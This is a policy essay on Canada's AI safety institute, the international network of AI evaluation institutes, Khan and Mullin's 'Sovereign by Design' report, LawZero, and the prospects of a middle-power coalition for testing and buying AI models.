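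Canada took part in the larger language tests that followed, which included Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and testing for this requires people who can write natural prompts in that language and judge the answers. Canada has many speakers of these languages, so it can help without much compute. In July 2025 the network published another joint exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability.

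### A narrower mission

The two largest institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February; it focuses on crime and national security and does not cover bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and its new tasks included protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation.

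The network dropped "safety" from its own name that December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The Americans still take part and hosted the San Diego meeting where members confirmed the change. But NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This needn't harm technical work on how to score a test, but it makes members very unlikely to jointly demand compulsory access to American models.

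In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and finished their first guide to best practice, written for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, logging tests and drawing out a model's full abilities. Small choices in how a test is run can change the result a lot. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a hacking task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An institute that allows one attempt and an institute that allows ten would both report correct numbers, but a minister who hears only one could easily misjudge the danger.

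Canada's contribution that month was its blog post on what evaluators should share. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or details of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could help attackers. The questions could also end up in training data, after which a good score would mean little. In its paper on testing with limited resources, the French institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and starting with lightweight tests, which is good advice for an institute with Canada's budget.

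AISI reports no new joint test from the Seoul meeting and lists the same ten members, which do not include Germany. In *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, Hogg (2026) reports that Canada works with Germany through a separate technology alliance, which Solomon showcased at a Montreal conference in September.

Khan is probably right that the Canadian institute will gain far more by working with allies than alone, at least on methods. Sharing methods saves it from having to invent its own, and its results are more useful if other countries can compare them with theirs. Access to models is harder to share. Canada and Britain both belonged to the network in spring 2026, but Britain's institute tested Claude Mythos Preview while Canada waited for access.

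### *Sovereign by Design*

Khan's advice about the institute is a small part of an argument about how Canada should depend on other countries. He and Sean Mullin set it out in March 2026 in *Sovereign by Design*, a Munk School report. They define AI sovereignty as freedom from coercion, so Canada can use foreign technology as long as nobody can use that dependence against it.

The report divides AI into seven layers: data, physical infrastructure, computer hardware, cloud infrastructure, foundation models (the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT), model operations and applications. Mullin and Khan rate the risk to each layer on five dimensions: whose laws apply, whether systems can keep running under attack or a trade threat, whether users can switch suppliers, whether people can form and express views freely, and whether Canadian companies can operate without economic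 pressure. The 35 ratings range from low to critical. According to RBC's summary of the method, a critical rating means that Canada depends on one or a few foreign sources with few workable substitutes.

Cloud infrastructure and computer hardware are identified as the critical chokepoints. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, and Nvidia designs most of them. Lowey reports that Khan doubts Canada could do much to change this within five or ten years. Khan sees cloud infrastructure as one of the main areas the country can control.

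Mullin and Khan offer three models for a sovereign cloud:

- In the self-hosted model, Canada would run the infrastructure itself.
- In the juridical model, a locally owned company would stand between the user and a foreign provider. Khan cites French and German arrangements for using Microsoft's technology.
- In the contractual model, Canada would buy directly from a company like Amazon but require that data stay in the country, that the government can audit the service, and that only the customer holds the encryption keys.

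Khan would save the strictest protection for the most sensitive data, such as national security files, partly because Canadian-owned infrastructure may cost more.

The published summaries of the report barely mention safety institutes. The Munk School (2026) lists seven priority options, none of them about safety institutes or model testing. The closest option is a partnership in which allied democracies would pool compute and produce open-source foundation models. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada needs data centres and its own cloud for AI sovereignty*, describes this partnership as one of two ways to avoid relying on foreign-controlled models. The other is to support Cohere.

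The emphasis makes sense for a report about coercion, since a dangerous model could harm Canadians without any foreign government pressuring them. But testing also involves the kind of dependence Mullin and Khan worry about, because the Canadian institute can examine an American model only if an American company lets it. On the Signal49 Research podcast, Khan listed a foreign power "restricting us from access to frontier models, period" among the threats to Canada. The United States showed that it could do this in June 2026, when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch", though the incident also highlighted the potential for dangerous capabilities.

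That August, Khan added safety to the argument in Policy Options, where he proposed a standing compact among middle powers that Canada already trusts on intelligence and defence. Members would pool compute, align safety standards and coordinate procurement as a "buyer's club", which he thinks would give each of them more bargaining power. He doesn't say what the standards should contain or how the compact would relate to the existing network.

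### Choosing what to be good at

Khan starts from the premise that a middle power can't do everything. "What if we just did one thing and got that right?" he asked at the Munk School webinar that Lowey covered. Even so, he wants Canada to build data centres, keep backing Cohere and put quantum technology first. For most AI models and applications, he would have Canada buy the best available product, then look for partners, and build its own only where it has a commercial advantage or a security need.

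On the RBC podcast with Yoshua Bengio, Khan said Europeans had realised that being the world's rule-maker wasn't enough, because without control of some of the infrastructure "they're trying to set rules on technologies that they don't steer". Janice Stein, the Munk School's founding director, is more critical, calling European AI regulation "an absolute disaster" that Canada can't risk copying. She thinks the rules went too far, whereas Khan is concerned that Europe lacked leverage, which would be a problem even for well-written rules.

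Khan discusses Bengio's LawZero more than any other safety project in this context. He took Canada's partnership with it as a sign that the government saw strong value in the work, and asked whether Australia, Britain, South Korea and Japan would also invest or become partners. Germany, which he hadn't named, joined Canada that September in the commitment of up to $300 million.

Bengio told RBC that he would prefer a deal with several governments to create AI as a public good, shared with everyone and not used for domination. He set up LawZero as a non-profit to avoid investors' pressure for quick results. It can do its early research by adapting existing open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and training much smaller ones, at a tiny fraction of what leading companies spend on a single model. If the method works, LawZero will need much more capital to scale it up, and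 Bengio hasn't decided whether a non-profit should do that or license the technology to others.

### Reliability as an export

To make the commercial case for this work, Khan gives the example of a model that makes things up 5% of the time, which is too often for sensitive work in health or finance. He says the country that came closest to 99.9% reliability in critical uses would have "a real competitive advantage".

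| Share of decisions that are correct | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Chance of completing 20 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 36% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 98% |

The last column, which assumes that errors are independent, matters because companies increasingly want agents that do a whole job, such as processing an insurance claim, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail more than half of all 20-step jobs. The table doesn't measure how serious the errors are, though, and ten leaks of customer records could cost a bank more than 500 clumsy sentences.

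A seller would also have to prove the figure. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 decisions, a tester needs to see it handle about 3,000 representative cases without a mistake, and would need a new set of cases for each use. Public institutes could help by setting testing methods that buyers in several countries trust. This would give the network's work on measurement commercial value, though Khan doesn't make that connection.

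Bengio thinks there is an opening because competition pushes the leading companies to focus on the short term and neglect reliability. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* similarly argues that reliable AI is an unmet need and that mid-sized powers can become trusted suppliers because they have strong data protection and the rule of law. But American companies also want hospitals and banks as customers, so they have good reason to make their AI reliable. Chatham House warns that finding a niche in AI takes large investment and a good sense of where the technology is heading. Bengio also says the frontier moves so fast that one breakthrough won't be enough.

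Reliability is also only part of safety. A model could answer medical questions almost perfectly and still help someone design a pathogen. Bengio wants his honest AI to address both unreliability and misuse, but Khan's sales argument depends only on reliability. If LawZero's funders come to care mostly about exports, its work on preventing misuse could suffer because it is less profitable.

### Would the big developers listen?

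In June 2026, policy advisers and advocates debated a middle-power coalition at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit attended under a rule that let it report the comments but not who made them. One adviser said that if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the bargaining chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition that would have them.

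The *Blueprint* puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. Even a coalition of every country except the United States and China would have less than a seventh of America's capacity. Meta alone has committed $13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, more than six times the federal government's $2 billion compute program, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

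The United States could also retaliate outside AI. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht expects a coalition to face pressure over trade and security cooperation, which only a committed bloc could hope to resist. Canada already faced some of this pressure in March 2026, when the US Trade Representative listed Canada's sovereign computing initiative as a trade barrier ahead of a review of the two countries' trade agreement with Mexico.

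Supporters answer that middle powers have other things to offer. Leicht says Canada and Britain have technical talent, and Britain also has state capacity. Another speaker in Ottawa, who had recently visited California, said that people working on frontier models at several American companies were very worried about the pace of development, doubted that their own government was acting in good faith, and wanted middle powers to do more. Those employees might help a coalition understand what to ask for, but they don't decide which governments get access to a model.

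Purchasing power looks more promising, and Khan's compact has the most to add to the network here. Governments could agree to buy only from developers that let an allied institute test their models before release. RBC notes that the trade agreement restricts demands for domestic computing facilities but excludes federal procurement, so Canada has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Threatening not to buy would work only if governments had other suppliers. Khan's advice to buy the best tools first makes that harder, since he says the best closed models are American. But he also points out that open-weight models are catching up, which makes it easier for buyers to switch. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and would need testing as well.

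Canada's government hasn't settled on a coalition without the United States. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition at the G7 summit in June, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it. The international testing board Solomon was discussing in September would also start with the G7, which includes the United States. Khan would recruit from the countries Canada trusts on intelligence and defence. The United States has been the foremost of these for decades, but a middle-power compact would exclude it and then have to bargain with its companies.
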